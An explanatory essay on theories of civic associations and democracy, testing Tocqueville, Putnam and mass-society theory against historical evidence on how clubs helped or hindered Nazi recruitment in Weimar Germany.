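# Clubs, Civic Associations and the Spread of Anti-Democratic Movements

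## What associations are expected to do for democracy

An association (in German, a *Verein*) is a voluntary membership group with its own rules and officers, such as a choir, a sports club or a veterans' league. Since the 1830s, many political thinkers have held that democracy is sturdier in countries with many such groups. Germany's first democracy, the Weimar Republic of 1918 to 1933, is an awkward case for this view because it had many clubs and still fell to the Nazi party. *Bowling for Adolf* (Voth, Voigtländer and Satyanath, 2013) found that the party signed up members faster in towns with more clubs. This result is surprising only if clubs are expected to strengthen democracy. Two theories give reasons to expect that, one based on what people learn in clubs and the other on what happens to people who belong to none.

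Civil society means the organised groups that stand between the family, the market and the state, such as trade unions and parents' associations at schools. Social capital means the networks, trust and habits of cooperation that let people act together. Neighbours who keep an eye on one another's houses have some, and Putnam points out in *Bowling Alone* (2000), which made the term famous, that they also protect a neighbour who is always travelling and never greets them.

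A bridging association brings together people of different classes or backgrounds, like a chess club where a postman plays a judge. A bonding association ties together people who are already alike, like a gentlemen's club that admits only the sons of prominent families. A real group can do both. The Knights of Columbus, an American fraternal order for Catholic men, bonds its members by religion and sex but bridges ethnic communities. Putnam therefore treats bridging and bonding as matters of degree. He admits he found no reliable nationwide measure that separates them, so sorting actual clubs into the two types is a matter of judgement.

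### Tocqueville's hopes and his warning

Alexis de Tocqueville, a young French magistrate, toured the United States in 1831. His *Democracy in America* describes neighbours who find a road blocked, form a deliberating body and clear the obstruction before anyone thinks of calling an official. He thought democracy could not do without this habit. In an aristocracy, a great lord can get things done alone because he commands his dependants, and the nobles together can stand up to a king. Democratic citizens are equal and individually weak. If they don't learn to act together, they can neither accomplish much nor defend themselves, and tyranny grows along with equality.

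People learn the art of association partly by running small joint ventures, which makes bigger ones easier. But Tocqueville thought political associations were especially important, calling them "large free schools" of the art. Joining one is less risky than entering a business partnership, which puts a member's money at stake. In a political association, people discover how a large number of strangers can keep order and work towards one goal, and they then use the skill in the rest of life. As he describes it, this useful skill includes surrendering one's own will to the common effort, and nothing about it is specifically democratic.

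Associations also give people a voice. When Tocqueville heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly sworn off spirits, he took it for a joke and wondered why they couldn't just drink water at home. He later realized that people who declare themselves together become a power that others can see and must listen to. This matters even more for a political minority. The winning party in America took all the offices, so the losers needed associations to show their numbers and try to change the majority's opinions. Tocqueville called free association a necessary guarantee against the tyranny of the majority.

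Tocqueville also called freedom of association dangerous, a warning his later admirers tend to omit. His example was a convention in Philadelphia in October 1831, where more than two hundred opponents of the federal tariff debated for ten days like a legislature and declared the tariff unconstitutional. He thought the meeting had probably prepared the malcontents for their open revolt against the trade laws the following year. He wrote that elsewhere freedom of association could change from "the element of life" into "an element of destruction."

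Tocqueville thought political associations became more dangerous where large parties had no hope of ever winning a majority but felt strong enough to fight, and where people were new to liberty and saw association as a right to attack the government. Such groups organise like armies, with a few leaders and members who answer to a watchword and give up their own judgement. He believed universal suffrage was perhaps the strongest restraint, because once everybody votes, no minority can pretend to speak for a silent majority.

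All of this applies to political associations. Tocqueville was much less concerned about clubs with no political purpose. He observed that governments liked them because they kept people's minds off public affairs, and he did not worry that a club such as a choir might help a dictator.

### Putnam and the case for trust

Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, gave the argument its modern form. He studied Italy's regional governments for twenty years and found that they performed very differently despite having the same formal structure. In his article *Bowling Alone*, Putnam (1995) reports that the well-run regions had higher voter turnout, newspaper readership and membership in choral societies and football clubs. He concluded that these civic networks were a precondition for good government and economic modernity.

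*Civic community and civic engagement* (Smith, 2001) sets out the reasoning, which borrows from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose the treasurer of a choir is tempted to cheat a fellow singer over a used car. He might get away with it in a town of strangers, but in a town with many clubs he will meet his victim and the victim's friends again, and he risks losing whatever he expected from all of those other dealings. News about who is reliable also travels quickly through these networks. People who deal with each other in several settings learn what others expect of them, and a past success, such as building a hall for the choir, gives them a pattern to copy.

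Democracy needs associations to build a wider kind of trust than two singers have in each other. Putnam distinguishes specific reciprocity, where people exchange one favour for another, from generalized reciprocity, where people help without expecting any particular return because they are confident that somebody will help them later. A volunteer fire department in Oregon put the idea on a T-shirt for its fund-raiser: "Come to our breakfast, we'll come to your fire." The slogan describes an exchange, but the firefighters also come to the fires of people who did not attend the breakfast.

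The political scientist Berman argues that German clubs deepened the country's divisions. In *Revisiting "Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic"*, she sorts the claimed benefits of associations into internal and external ones. Internally, members learn to lead and organise. Externally, associations bring together people's interests and give them a base for collective action. She quotes Putnam's conclusion from the Italian study: "Democratic government is strengthened, not weakened, when it faces a vigorous civil society."

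Putnam's Italian study compared how well governments worked in an existing democracy that no large movement was about to abolish. What makes a government work well may not help a democracy survive an attack. Putnam also cites a 1991 survey of 35 countries, in which countries with more association members had more trusting citizens. This correlation would also appear if trusting people simply joined more clubs.

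The theory depends on members meeting each other. Putnam sets aside large mailing-list organisations, whose typical member writes a cheque and perhaps reads a newsletter, because two such members are no more connected than two fans of the same baseball team. A rise in this kind of membership is therefore weak evidence of rising trust, and a local bowling league can matter more than a national lobby with millions of members.

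Putnam acknowledged that social capital can do harm, noting that Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, relied on a network of friends bound by reciprocity. He expected harm to outsiders to come more often from bonding ties, since strong loyalty within a group can breed hostility to those outside it. Testifying to the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress in *Hearing on the State of Social Capital in America*, Putnam (2017) compared social capital to chemistry, which schools still teach even though some people use it to build bombs, because malevolent uses are "relatively rare". The comparison assumes that the harms are scattered and small relative to the benefits, but the capture of even one democracy would be a large harm, however rarely it happened.

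### Mass-society theory and the isolated follower

The other theory, mass-society theory, holds that dictators find their followers among isolated people who belong to few groups. It grew out of the work of scholars after 1945, many of them refugees, who wanted to know who had followed Hitler. A common answer was that his followers had belonged to no groups.

The most famous statement of the idea that anti-democratic movements recruit most easily among people who belong to no organization is in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), by Hannah Arendt, a German-born philosopher who had fled the Nazis. Arendt argued that in the old European order most people took no part in politics, but their class gave them a place and some party looked after its interests. War, inflation and unemployment broke up the classes. The parties then had no clear interests left to represent, and the people they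 had spoken for became a mass of furious individuals who shared only contempt for those in charge. In her account, the Nazis recruited people whom every other party had written off as too apathetic or too stupid. Their movement drew in the "completely unorganized" earlier and more easily than it drew the sociable members of the traditional parties.

In Arendt's view, the recruits to a totalitarian movement were not just apathetic about politics but had lost even their self-interest and felt expendable. A businessman who ignores politics because he is busy getting rich still has interests to protect, and she thought such people an obstacle to the movement. Her account is a claim about who joined an actual party, so it can be checked by comparing the party's members with their neighbours.

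In *The Politics of Mass Society* (1959), the sociologist William Kornhauser argues that mass movements find most of their recruits in the parts of society with the fewest social ties. As Mennell (2017) explains in *The Social Bases of Democracy Revisited*, Kornhauser distinguishes four kinds of society by how exposed leaders are to pressure from the public and how easily leaders can mobilise ordinary people.

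| | Ordinary people hard to mobilise | Ordinary people easy to mobilise |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders insulated from the public** | Communal society (the traditional village order) | Totalitarian society |
| **Leaders open to the public** | Pluralist society (stable democracy) | Mass society |

Independent groups shield leaders from passing public moods and give ordinary people attachments close to home, so that a distant agitator has less to offer them. Without these groups, a pluralist society becomes a mass society, which may then become totalitarian. Kornhauser thought sudden change was the usual trigger. Cities that grow very fast uproot people before new associations can form, and popular rule that abruptly replaces autocracy tends to produce movements that may destroy it. Mennell gives Weimar as the classic example of the latter.

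Mass-society theory makes two predictions that can be checked against records. People who joined the Nazi party should have belonged to fewer clubs than their neighbours, and towns with many clubs should have resisted the party better than towns with few. One prediction can be true without the other. A town with many clubs might still have drawn its Nazis from the few residents who belonged to none, so evidence about towns cannot by itself show what kind of person joined the party.

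### The Weimar Republic in dates

Revolutionaries proclaimed the republic on 9 November 1918, as Germany was losing the First World War and the Kaiser's government collapsed. An elected assembly meeting in Weimar adopted the republic's constitution in the summer of 1919. Women and men voted on equal terms from the start, so the republic had the safeguard Tocqueville trusted most.

In November 1923 Adolf Hitler tried to seize power by force in Munich and failed. The authorities banned the Nazi party and imprisoned him. After his release he refounded the party legally in February 1925. From then on it sought power through elections, though its uniformed stormtroopers kept fighting in the streets. Voth and colleagues note that by 1928 the party had 100,000 members in some 1,400 local chapters but drew only 2.6 percent of the national vote. Because it built its organisation before it won many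 votes, historians of its rise study its membership as well as its election results.

| National election | Nazi share of the vote |
|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | 43.9% |

The Depression falls between the first two rows. On 20 July 1932 the republic was weakened by its conservative chancellor, Franz von Papen, rather than by the Nazis, when he used a presidential emergency decree to depose the government of Prussia and take over its police. Prussia was by far the largest German state, with about three-fifths of the population, and a stable coalition under the Social Democrats had governed it for most of the republic's life.

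President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, when the Nazi party had about 850,000 members. The election that March was no longer free, because the government had suspended civil liberties and was arresting Communists, and stormtroopers were terrorising opponents. Even so, the Nazis fell short of a majority. Later that month parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it, and by mid-July the Nazi party was the only legal one.

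### Reading the statistics

Much of the evidence on clubs and Nazis comes as a standardized effect, which is how many standard deviations an outcome differs by when the supposed cause is one standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.) In an invented example, towns average three associations per 1,000 inhabitants (their association density), with a standard deviation of one. An effect of 0.2 would then mean that a town with four per 1,000 tends to be a fifth of a standard deviation higher in Nazi recruitment than a town with three. That effect is modest. If density were the only factor in the calculation, it would account for 4 percent of the variation in recruitment between towns. A control variable is another feature, such as the share of Catholics or of blue-collar workers, that researchers hold constant to compare towns that are alike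 in that respect. Controls account only for measured differences, so an unmeasured difference between towns can still produce the whole pattern.

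## How a club could spread a movement or block one

A correlation between clubs and Nazi recruitment does not show what happened inside the clubs. A club could help a movement in at least six ways and hinder it in at least three, and several could operate in the same club at once.

### How clubs can help a movement

The simplest way a club could spread a movement is by bringing people into contact with its members. The Nazi party's 100,000 members in 1928 were roughly one German in 620. If they had been spread evenly across the country, a choir of 60 would have had about a one in eleven chance of including a Nazi. Somebody who belonged to five clubs of that size, with no other members in common, would have had nearly a two in five chance of meeting one. Clubs should therefore matter most while a movement is small, as Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) argue in *Bowling for Fascism*, the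 full study behind *Bowling for Adolf*, because once a party is large, most people have a friend or relative in it anyway.

People also judge a message by who delivers it. One Nazi Party member recalled that he stopped thinking of the party as "a group of criminals" when he found out that a calm, quiet colleague whom he greatly respected was a local Nazi leader. His account is good evidence that trust in a person can extend to that person's movement, but a poor guide to how often this happens. He was writing for an essay competition on why he had become a Nazi, and people who met such a colleague and remained unimpressed did not enter. He also says "colleague", so the two may have met at work rather than in a club.

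Converting a club's officers can bring a movement many people at once, because members are used to following them. In small-town Bavaria in 1931 and 1932, the Nazis won over two prominent men from a rival party, the Bavarian People's Party. Satyanath and colleagues report that both men were active in the fire brigade, the gymnastics association and the theatre club, and that their conversion gave the local Nazis a major boost.

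Infiltration means that party activists deliberately join existing associations to win over their members or take their offices. From outside, it can look just like conversion, because either can leave a club with a Nazi chairman. Researchers could use membership records to tell them apart, since a converted chairman would have joined the club long before the party, while an infiltrator would usually have joined the party first. Some organised recruitment falls between the two, because it is deliberate but uses ties that party members already have. Bernhard Rust, the Nazi leader for the Hannover region, for example, wanted branch leaders to look into each member's relatives and colleagues and assign canvassing tasks accordingly.

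A movement also needs rooms to meet in and people who can run a meeting. Local Nazi chapters collected dues, signed up members and put on social and cultural events, and the treasurer of a gymnastics club would have known how to do all of this. Tocqueville saw associations as schools where citizens learn to organize, but people can also use those skills in an anti-democratic movement. A club can even help without any of its members changing their minds, for example by renting its hall to a party that most of them dislike.

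Finally, clubs can make people less afraid to express an extreme view. Some people hold such a view but keep quiet because they expect to lose friends. If a popular member says the same thing at the bar and nobody objects, they learn that it is safe to agree. Satyanath and colleagues cite research on the Tea Party, an American conservative movement, in which many more people favoured the movement once they saw large numbers supporting it. This research is about crowds of supporters, so it supports the general idea more than its application to clubs.

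### How clubs can get in its way

A party that blames Jews or socialists for the country's troubles should have a harder time persuading a man who has sung in a choir with one for ten years. But such friendships need clubs that mix people, and many German clubs didn't mix them. Workers had their own choirs, while industrialists and nobles met in gentlemen's and riding clubs. Hiking and chess clubs were more mixed. Even there, friendship might not have been enough, since people can make an exception for a friend and still despise the friend's group.

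Rival loyalties can keep people out of a movement. German Catholics were at first less inclined than Protestants to support the Nazis. Satyanath and colleagues attribute this to an old distrust of the nationalist right, which had campaigned against Catholics under Bismarck, and to the Catholics' own party, the Centre. The church also organised much of their social life. These were bonding ties, the type Putnam expected to do most of the harm, but for a while they seem to have protected Catholics from the movement's appeal.

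Rival loyalties can also help people leave a movement. Rosenblum (2021), in *Thoughts on Uncivil Civil Society 2021*, points out that a militia or a cult gives its members status and purpose, which they lose if they quit. She argues that they are more likely to leave if another group, such as a congregation, offers them approval and company. This seems plausible, though her evidence is mostly testimony from people who got out. Overlapping memberships also help recruiters, because a party member who belongs to three clubs can reach people in all three.

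Associations also let people refuse together. A party can easily punish one shopkeeper who won't hang up its flag, but punishing forty who refuse on the same day is much harder. Each of the forty needs to know beforehand that the others will refuse, and they can find out at an association's weekly meetings. Some groups exist to strengthen other people's resistance. Rosenblum mentions the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that tracks extremists and publicises what they do. She thinks such work should aim to steady the disoriented majority rather than convert the extremists. But the ability to act together doesn't guarantee that people will resist, since the members of a shooting club can agree to stand by their Jewish members or to throw them out.

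### Two imaginary towns

Suppose a new anti-democratic party starts with 20 members in each of two hypothetical towns. In the town with few clubs, the party grows by 30 percent a year. In the town with many clubs, members meet more people and the party grows by 45 percent a year. After one year the two branches have 26 and 29 members, a small gap. After five years they have about 74 and 128.

The figures are invented but realistic. In the towns that Satyanath and colleagues studied, Nazi membership grew by an average of about 34 percent a year from 1925 to 1928. Growth was about 18 percentage points faster where association density was one standard deviation higher, which is about half as fast again, as in the imaginary towns. From 1929 to 1932, average growth was 63 percent a year, but the gap fell to about 6 points.

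Now let a democratic party with 200 members recruit through the same clubs, which speed up its growth by half as well.

| Members after five years | Few clubs | Many clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-democratic party (starts with 20, grows 30% or 45% a year) | 74 | 128 |
| Democratic party with equal appeal (starts with 200, grows 30% or 45%) | 743 | 1,282 |
| Democratic party with less appeal (starts with 200, grows 10% or 15%) | 322 | 402 |

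If the two parties are equally appealing, the democrats stay ten times as large as their rival in both towns. If the democrats have less appeal, the rival eventually overtakes them in both towns, after fourteen years in the one with few clubs and ten in the one with many. Clubs multiply the growth of both parties, so they affect how soon one overtakes the other, but which party wins depends on how many members each starts with and how attractive it is.

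This arithmetic assumes that nobody quits, the town never runs out of recruits, no government bans a party, and no depression changes its appeal. It also assumes that nobody finds a Nazi off-putting and that people never refuse together. Because it includes none of the ways clubs can block a movement, it cannot show them doing so.

It also assumes that politics comes up in clubs. *The Good, the Bland, and the Ugly* (2020), a survey of research on volunteering, describes much of what civic groups do as shallow and apolitical. But *Politicization in Associations* (von Erlach, 2005) reports that members of associations are more politically active and more interested in politics than non-members. Here too, the members may have been more political before they joined.

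### When the same clubs help one party and hurt another

The example also treats both parties as equally at home in the clubs. Satyanath, Voigtlaender and Voth (2013), in the working-paper version of *Bowling for Fascism*, drop this assumption in a small formal model. A newcomer to politics meets R people by chance and A people through associations. A share p of the townspeople supports a certain party, and so does a share q of the people in associations. The newcomer's chance of choosing the party equals its share among everyone he meets:

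(R × p + A × q) / (R + A)

Suppose a man meets 20 people by chance, and a small party has 1 percent of the town but 3 percent of club members. If he also meets 10 people through clubs, the probability that he chooses the party is about 1.7 percent. If he meets 30 through clubs, it rises to 2.2 percent. For a big party with 30 percent of the town but only 20 percent of club members, the same increase in club contacts lowers the probability from about 27 percent to 24 percent.

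More clubs help a party only when q is greater than p, meaning that its supporters are more common in clubs than in the town. A new party can meet this condition easily. With 1 percent of the town, it needs only one supporter in a choir of 60 to exceed its share, while a party with 30 percent needs at least 19. In the model, small parties therefore have an advantage in clubs, but only if their supporters join. Two parties can both gain, as in the imaginary towns, if both have more than their share of club members and win over people who previously supported nobody.

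Satyanath and colleagues suspect that the Nazis gained more from clubs than other small parties did because the Nazi message suited the clubs' middle-class outlook. If so, the formula leaves out something important, because it treats meeting a Communist as just as persuasive as meeting a Nazi.

### Whether clubs only amplify

According to the amplifier view, associations spread whatever ideas are present and have no democratic leaning of their own. Roßteutscher (2002), in *Advocate or Reflection?*, argues that public culture changes first and clubs follow. Today's clubs are more democratic than past ones because the societies around them are more democratic.

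Roßteutscher argues that clubs amplify a culture, rather than just mirror it, because joiners are the active part of society and pick up new ideas more readily than other people do. She uses this to explain why surveys find a modest link between belonging to associations and holding civic attitudes. If she is right, the link comes from the kind of people who join and the times they live in, and the same people would have been quick to adopt anti-democratic ideas in a different decade.

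Countries that are not democracies offer one test of the amplifier view. *Social Capital Worldwide* uses data from 70 countries in the World Values Survey, a large international opinion poll, and finds that social capital stabilises authoritarian rule. Where democracy is absent, trust and participation go with more popular support for the rulers, less protest that threatens them and more undemocratic ideas about government. This fits the amplifier view and counts against the idea that clubs teach democracy wherever they are. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Authoritarian governments often decide which associations may exist, so the clubs that people can join may be the loyal ones. People who live under such governments also have reason to be careful with pollsters.

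The amplifier view does not easily explain the early Nazis. Roßteutscher writes of dominant cultural traits, and a party with 2.6 percent of the vote was hardly dominant. Her account could still fit if resentment of the republic was already common in middle-class clubs and the party gave it political expression. But this needs evidence from what club members said and did at the time. Without it, someone could use the view to explain any outcome by deciding afterwards which ideas must have been common.

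### Bad civil society

In 2001 the political scientists Simone Chambers and Jeffrey Kopstein raised a different objection to the enthusiasm for associations. They restated and partly corrected it twenty years later in *Revisiting 'Bad Civil Society'* (Chambers and Kopstein 2021). They argue that the belonging, cooperation and trust people find in a group do not necessarily make them better democratic citizens, because the effect depends on what the group believes. Their example is a women's reading group at a church. An observer who knows only that its members have grown close cannot tell whether they are reading *The Color Purple*, Alice Walker's novel about Black women in the American South, or *The Turner Diaries*, a white-supremacist fantasy of race war.

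"Bad Civil Society" (2001) uses that term for groups that promote hatred. It argues that these groups are a concern even when they are too small to threaten the state, because their ideas can spread into the mainstream. It points to talk radio, which carried the views of hate groups to millions of people who would never have joined one. If this is right, counting members understates a group's influence.

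Chambers and Kopstein's account also contradicts Roßteutscher's, since they have ideas flowing from fringe associations into society, whereas she has them flowing from society into associations. Both could happen, but they call for different remedies, because there is little point in worrying about clubs if they only follow the culture.

Chambers and Kopstein now think they were wrong to expect recruits to come from the bottom of the economic ladder. Some of the people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had flown in or driven expensive pickups, and had stayed in good hotels. The two scholars still think that joiners feel the system has failed them, but they now give much more weight to lost status and racial resentment.

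Judging groups by their beliefs works well for militias but less well for apolitical groups such as choirs. Even a pigeon breeders' club with no politics could provide a movement with recruits, a hall and a respected chairman.

Two groups with the same beliefs can treat their members very differently, which is an objection to judging groups by belief alone. One group lets members keep their old friends and leave when they like, while the other takes up all their evenings and teaches them to fear outsiders. Rosenblum borrows the sociologist Lewis Coser's term "greedy institutions" for groups of the second kind, which cut members off from people who might weaken the group's hold on them. A group's internal practices therefore matter too, and in her account the most important is whether people can come and go.

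She is much more doubtful about laws that try to make associations internally democratic. American law, for example, made the Jaycees, a civic organisation for young men, admit women as full members. Such laws work on groups that obey them, but an armed militia may not. Internal democracy would also not be enough, because a club's members could still vote for a Nazi as chairman.

### What four accounts predict

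Besides trust, Tocqueville's modern followers expected dense networks of associations to provide groups that monitor the state and places to debate public questions, as Barndt (2005) notes in a review of Armony's *The Dubious Link*. They also expected members to become politically active, a claim that van der Meer and van Ingen examine in *Schools of democracy?* But joining the Nazi party was also political activity, so a rise in activity alone would not show that Tocqueville's followers were right.

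Mass-society theory makes a similar prediction about towns, and the two traditions are related. An essay in New Left Review credits Arendt with combining Tocqueville's ideas with Marx's in her account of totalitarianism. But only mass-society theory requires the movement's recruits to be isolated.

In a fourth account, Berman argues that political institutions determine whether an active civil society helps or harms democracy. This is compatible with the amplifier view, and a town where the Nazis grew quickly through its clubs would fit both. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to compare towns with similar opinions under governments of different strength.

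| Account | A movement in a town with many clubs | Its first recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Mass society | Grows more slowly | People who belong to few groups |
| Tocqueville and Putnam | Grows more slowly, especially if the clubs are bridging | No firm prediction |
| Amplifier view | Grows faster if its ideas are already common there | Active club members |
| Political institutions decide | Grows faster if government and parties are weak | Active people whom the established parties have failed |

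## Histories of Weimar towns and party members

Historians studied the Nazis' early recruits town by town long before anyone compared clubs across Germany. They worked from party files, club records, newspapers and the memories of people who lived through the period. Berman (1997), in *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic*, combined much of their work to argue that clubs helped destroy the republic because its parties and government were weak.

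### From weak parties to busy clubs

Berman's argument starts in 1871, when the new German Empire gave adult men the vote without giving their representatives control of the government. Turnout rose from 51 percent that year to 77 percent in 1887. The liberal parties, which represented much of the Protestant middle class, were not ready for so many voters because they were loose circles of local notables with few branches and did little between elections. When the economy slumped in the late 1870s, shopkeepers, white-collar workers and industrialists founded associations to demand help from the state, and another wave followed in the 1890s. Berman concludes that Germans turned to clubs when politics failed them, so the growth in clubs was a sign of trouble.

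Some of the new groups had features that Putnam's followers admire. The Navy League and the Pan-German League, two nationalist associations, let ordinary members take part in decisions and deserving ones rise to office. They also claimed to unite Germans of every class. Choirs were less political, but the sociologist Max Weber doubted that they taught citizenship. He thought a man who expresses powerful feelings in song every day, without acting on them, easily becomes a good citizen only in the passive sense.

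Clubs also reflected the country's existing divisions. The Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party built up clubs for their own voters, so socialists, Catholics and middle-class Protestants joined separate choirs and birdwatching societies.

In the Weimar Republic, many middle-class voters wanted one party to unite them against the socialists, but they had to choose among two liberal parties, a conservative one and several smaller rivals. The great inflation of 1922 and 1923, and the harsh measures that ended it, left many of them feeling poorer and resentful of both workers and big business. In 1924 the two liberal parties together won only about 15 percent of the vote, and by 1928 small splinter parties were winning more votes than the old parties of the centre. Meanwhile, gymnastics, singing and folklore clubs were recruiting members and holding frequent tournaments and conferences.

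The Stahlhelm ("steel helmet"), a league of First World War veterans with more than 500,000 members at its peak, shows how clubs could weaken the parties before the Nazis were strong. It drew men from different classes and regions, encouraged them to take part and had a fairly democratic internal structure, but it also wanted rearmament and more territory. In the mid-1920s it grew disillusioned with the parties it had worked with, and many members shifted their loyalty from those parties to the league. It had trouble attracting men too young to have fought, however, and the Nazis gained most from the voters it had pulled away.

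The Nazis had courted urban workers without much success. From 1926 they turned to the middle class and later to farmers, looking for "joiners", people who already belonged to several clubs. These recruits could run a meeting and knew their fellow members' worries, which helped the party adapt its message to each group. In Berman's account, the party had captured enough associations by the early 1930s to build a strong local organisation and a coalition across classes, which no middle-class party had managed.

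The weakest step in this argument is the claim that people joined clubs because the parties had failed them. The evidence is mostly that the two happened at the same time, and Germans had other reasons to join clubs in the 1920s. The eight-hour day gave many workers free evenings, and the revolution allowed some groups to organise for the first time.

Berman also claims that the Nazis could never have won over so many people if civil society had been weaker. One country's history cannot test this because it provides no comparison case with fewer clubs, but Satyanath and colleagues later compared German towns that had many clubs with towns that had few.

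### Division, the state and Reiter's objection

In *Uncivil Civil Society*, a 2021 series of essays, Berman puts more weight on Germany's divisions. Bismarck, the Empire's first chancellor, had treated socialists and Catholics as enemies of the Reich, and after the First World War the radical right accused the socialists of stabbing the army in the back. Clubs that recruited within one camp deepened these hostilities. She writes that clubs are likely to be crucial in making democracy work when they bring the camps together.

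This changes her advice. In 1997 she thought more bowling leagues would do American democracy little good unless its political institutions also recovered, but in 2021 she urged philanthropists to promote associations where Americans of different politics and backgrounds meet.

The German evidence in her first article supports this only in part. The Stahlhelm and many middle-class clubs brought together people of different occupations and incomes, and she thinks this sense of unity was one reason people preferred them to the parties. But a club with members from many occupations may still have none who vote for the left.

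Reiter (2009), in *Civil Society and Democracy*, argues that Berman misread how Weimar's citizens organised and so drew the wrong conclusions about civil society in general. Reiter thinks Berman gave the state too large a role because political scientists had no theory for judging how democratic civil society itself was. Reiter proposes judging it by its internal diversity and by the quality of its democratic representation and procedure.

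The voting record partly supports this objection. Workers and Catholics lived under the same national governments as Protestant shopkeepers but were less likely to vote for the Nazis, so the state alone cannot explain who voted for them. Berman can reply that her argument was also about parties, and that workers and Catholics had parties with close ties to their clubs. The Stahlhelm is harder for Reiter to explain, since its members were fairly diverse and its procedures fairly democratic, yet it worked against the republic.

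### Marburg and Northeim

The most detailed counts come from Marburg, a university town in Hesse, where the historian Rudy Koshar traced the other memberships of local Nazis. Berman reports that Koshar found at least 46 party members with 73 other affiliations from before the election of September 1930. For the whole period before Hitler became chancellor, he found at least 200 (84 of them students) with 375 other affiliations, or nearly two each. Satyanath and colleagues add that new party members in Marburg belonged to more clubs, on average, than people who did not join, which is the opposite of what mass-society theory predicts.

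These affiliations included student fraternities, occupational associations and candidate lists for the town council, as well as sports clubs. Koshar could also count only people in surviving records, and Nazis who had no other affiliations were the least likely to appear there, so the true average may be lower.

One of the Nazis Koshar studied was a salesman called Emil Wissner. He had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904 and to an association of white-collar employees since 1921. He joined the party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to recruit many new members for it. He had not joined the gymnastics clubs to infiltrate them, since he became a member sixteen years before the Nazi party existed.

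By January 1933 about one in four of Marburg's voluntary groups had at least one Nazi member. This was a wide reach for a party that had been tiny five years earlier. But Koshar found no Nazis in most of the groups, and having one member in a choir did not mean the party controlled it.

Koshar thought the party gained its good name in clubs and also through conversations in shops, classrooms and homes, which he called "the unplanned propaganda of daily social life." If a gymnast heard good things about the party at the club, at the market and from his brother-in-law, it is hard to tell how much the club contributed to his opinion of it.

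Northeim, a town of about 10,000 people in the Prussian province of Hannover, became famous through *The Nazi Seizure of Power* (1965) by the American historian William Sheridan Allen, who at first disguised the town as "Thalburg". Allen combined newspapers and official records with interviews. He counted 161 clubs in the town, about one for every sixty residents, and found that many followed class lines. Wilhelm Spannaus, one of Northeim's first Nazis, was a well-liked bookseller active in the church and in local cultural life. Some townspeople reasoned that the party must be all right if he was in it.

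Abel's essay writer, a convert, described the same effect of personal trust, but here the account comes from neighbours. Allen, however, gave more weight to fear of the Depression, middle-class hostility to the Social Democrats and the party's constant campaigning.

Interviews are better evidence for such impressions than for numbers. Allen estimated that the town had only about forty real party members before 1933, apparently relying on three residents, none of them Nazis, interviewed some thirty years later.

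Studies like these can show how clubs helped the party in a particular place, but not how often this happened, because historians tend to choose towns with good records or a striking story. A study of one town also cannot separate one cause from another. Marburg, for example, had a lively club life and an active Nazi party, but it also had many students, who were among the first groups to join.

Membership records show how risky it is to generalise from one place. Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026) digitised nearly all the surviving party membership cards for *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*. They found that about 95 percent of the variation in membership between municipalities lay within counties, so neighbouring places often differed greatly. Around half of all municipalities had no recorded member even in January 1933. Some of this variation is chance, because the median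 municipality had only about 240 inhabitants and a single family could change its figures. Even so, a historian who had studied a neighbouring town might have reached very different conclusions.

### Converts, infiltrators and the farmers' league

Zdenek Zofka's study of a rural district in Bavaria is a leading source for the view that the Nazi Party grew by converting respected local people. His examples include two prominent club members from the Bavarian People's Party who joined the Nazis in 1931 and 1932. The Nazi Party was already one of the country's largest by then, so these conversions cannot help explain how it survived its early years. The men's neighbours may also have followed them because they were politicians, rather than because they belonged to the same clubs. Or the two men may have switched because they sensed that their supporters were already drifting towards the Nazis.

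Satyanath and colleagues cite Jeremy Noakes, who studied Lower Saxony, for the rival view that the Nazis weakened clubs from within by infiltrating them. The clearest case is the Reichslandbund, a national farmers' league with 5.6 million members that had worked with several middle-class parties. In November 1930 the Nazi farm-policy office under R. Walther Darré gave instructions to place party representatives in every village, cooperative and rural riding association.

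Darré planned to take over the league one position at a time, starting with the lower ranks. After the party did well in local elections in 1931, he pressed for top positions, and a Nazi became one of the league's four presidents. In 1932 the league endorsed the party. Darré then removed the remaining non-Nazis from influential posts. Berman uses the case to show how the party turned an existing organisation into a channel for its propaganda.

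The Nazis made their electoral breakthrough in September 1930, two months before the instruction went out, so the instruction cannot explain it. Many of the league's members were also fed up with its leaders and had begun to see the Nazis as possible champions of the farmers. Infiltration probably sped up a change that had already started.

The league was also an unusual target because it was a large lobby whose endorsement could influence votes, unlike that of a village pigeon breeders' club. An order to infiltrate everything is good evidence of what the party's leaders wanted, but members in an ordinary village may have lacked both the time and the numbers to carry it out.

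### Life stories written for a prize

The party member who changed his mind about the Nazis because of a quiet colleague was writing for a prize competition in 1934. Theodore Abel, an American sociologist, collected the entries.

In several of these accounts, people moved from one association to another before joining the Nazi Party. A bank clerk had belonged to the Wandervogel, a romantic youth movement devoted to hiking and music, which he called his "personal preparatory school for National Socialism". He then drifted into an antisemitic association and eventually into the party. After the war, a soldier joined several groups before becoming a Nazi. They included the Stahlhelm and the Jungdo, an antisemitic youth league that nevertheless favoured reconciliation with France.

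Both men wrote with hindsight. In 1934 a party member had good reason to present his whole youth as a path to the party, especially when competing for a prize. The Wandervogel also had an anti-authoritarian side, and the regime outlawed it after 1933, so it was not a dependable source of Nazis. Hikers from the same movement who took other paths were not invited to compete.

Bosshart and colleagues used a language model to classify the motives in 580 of Abel's accounts, counting a motive only if the writer gave it as a reason for joining. Most writers gave more than one motive.

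| Reason given for joining | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| National renewal or order | 63% |
| Social belonging | 53% |
| Anti-communism | 49% |
| Economic hardship | 29% |
| Antisemitism | 26% |

The figure for social belonging could equally support mass-society theory or count against it. One writer said that the comradeship had attracted him, but he might have been a lonely man who had found his first group or a keen gymnast who liked groups and joined another. The low figure for antisemitism is also hard to interpret, because people do not always list as a reason something that they and their readers take for granted.

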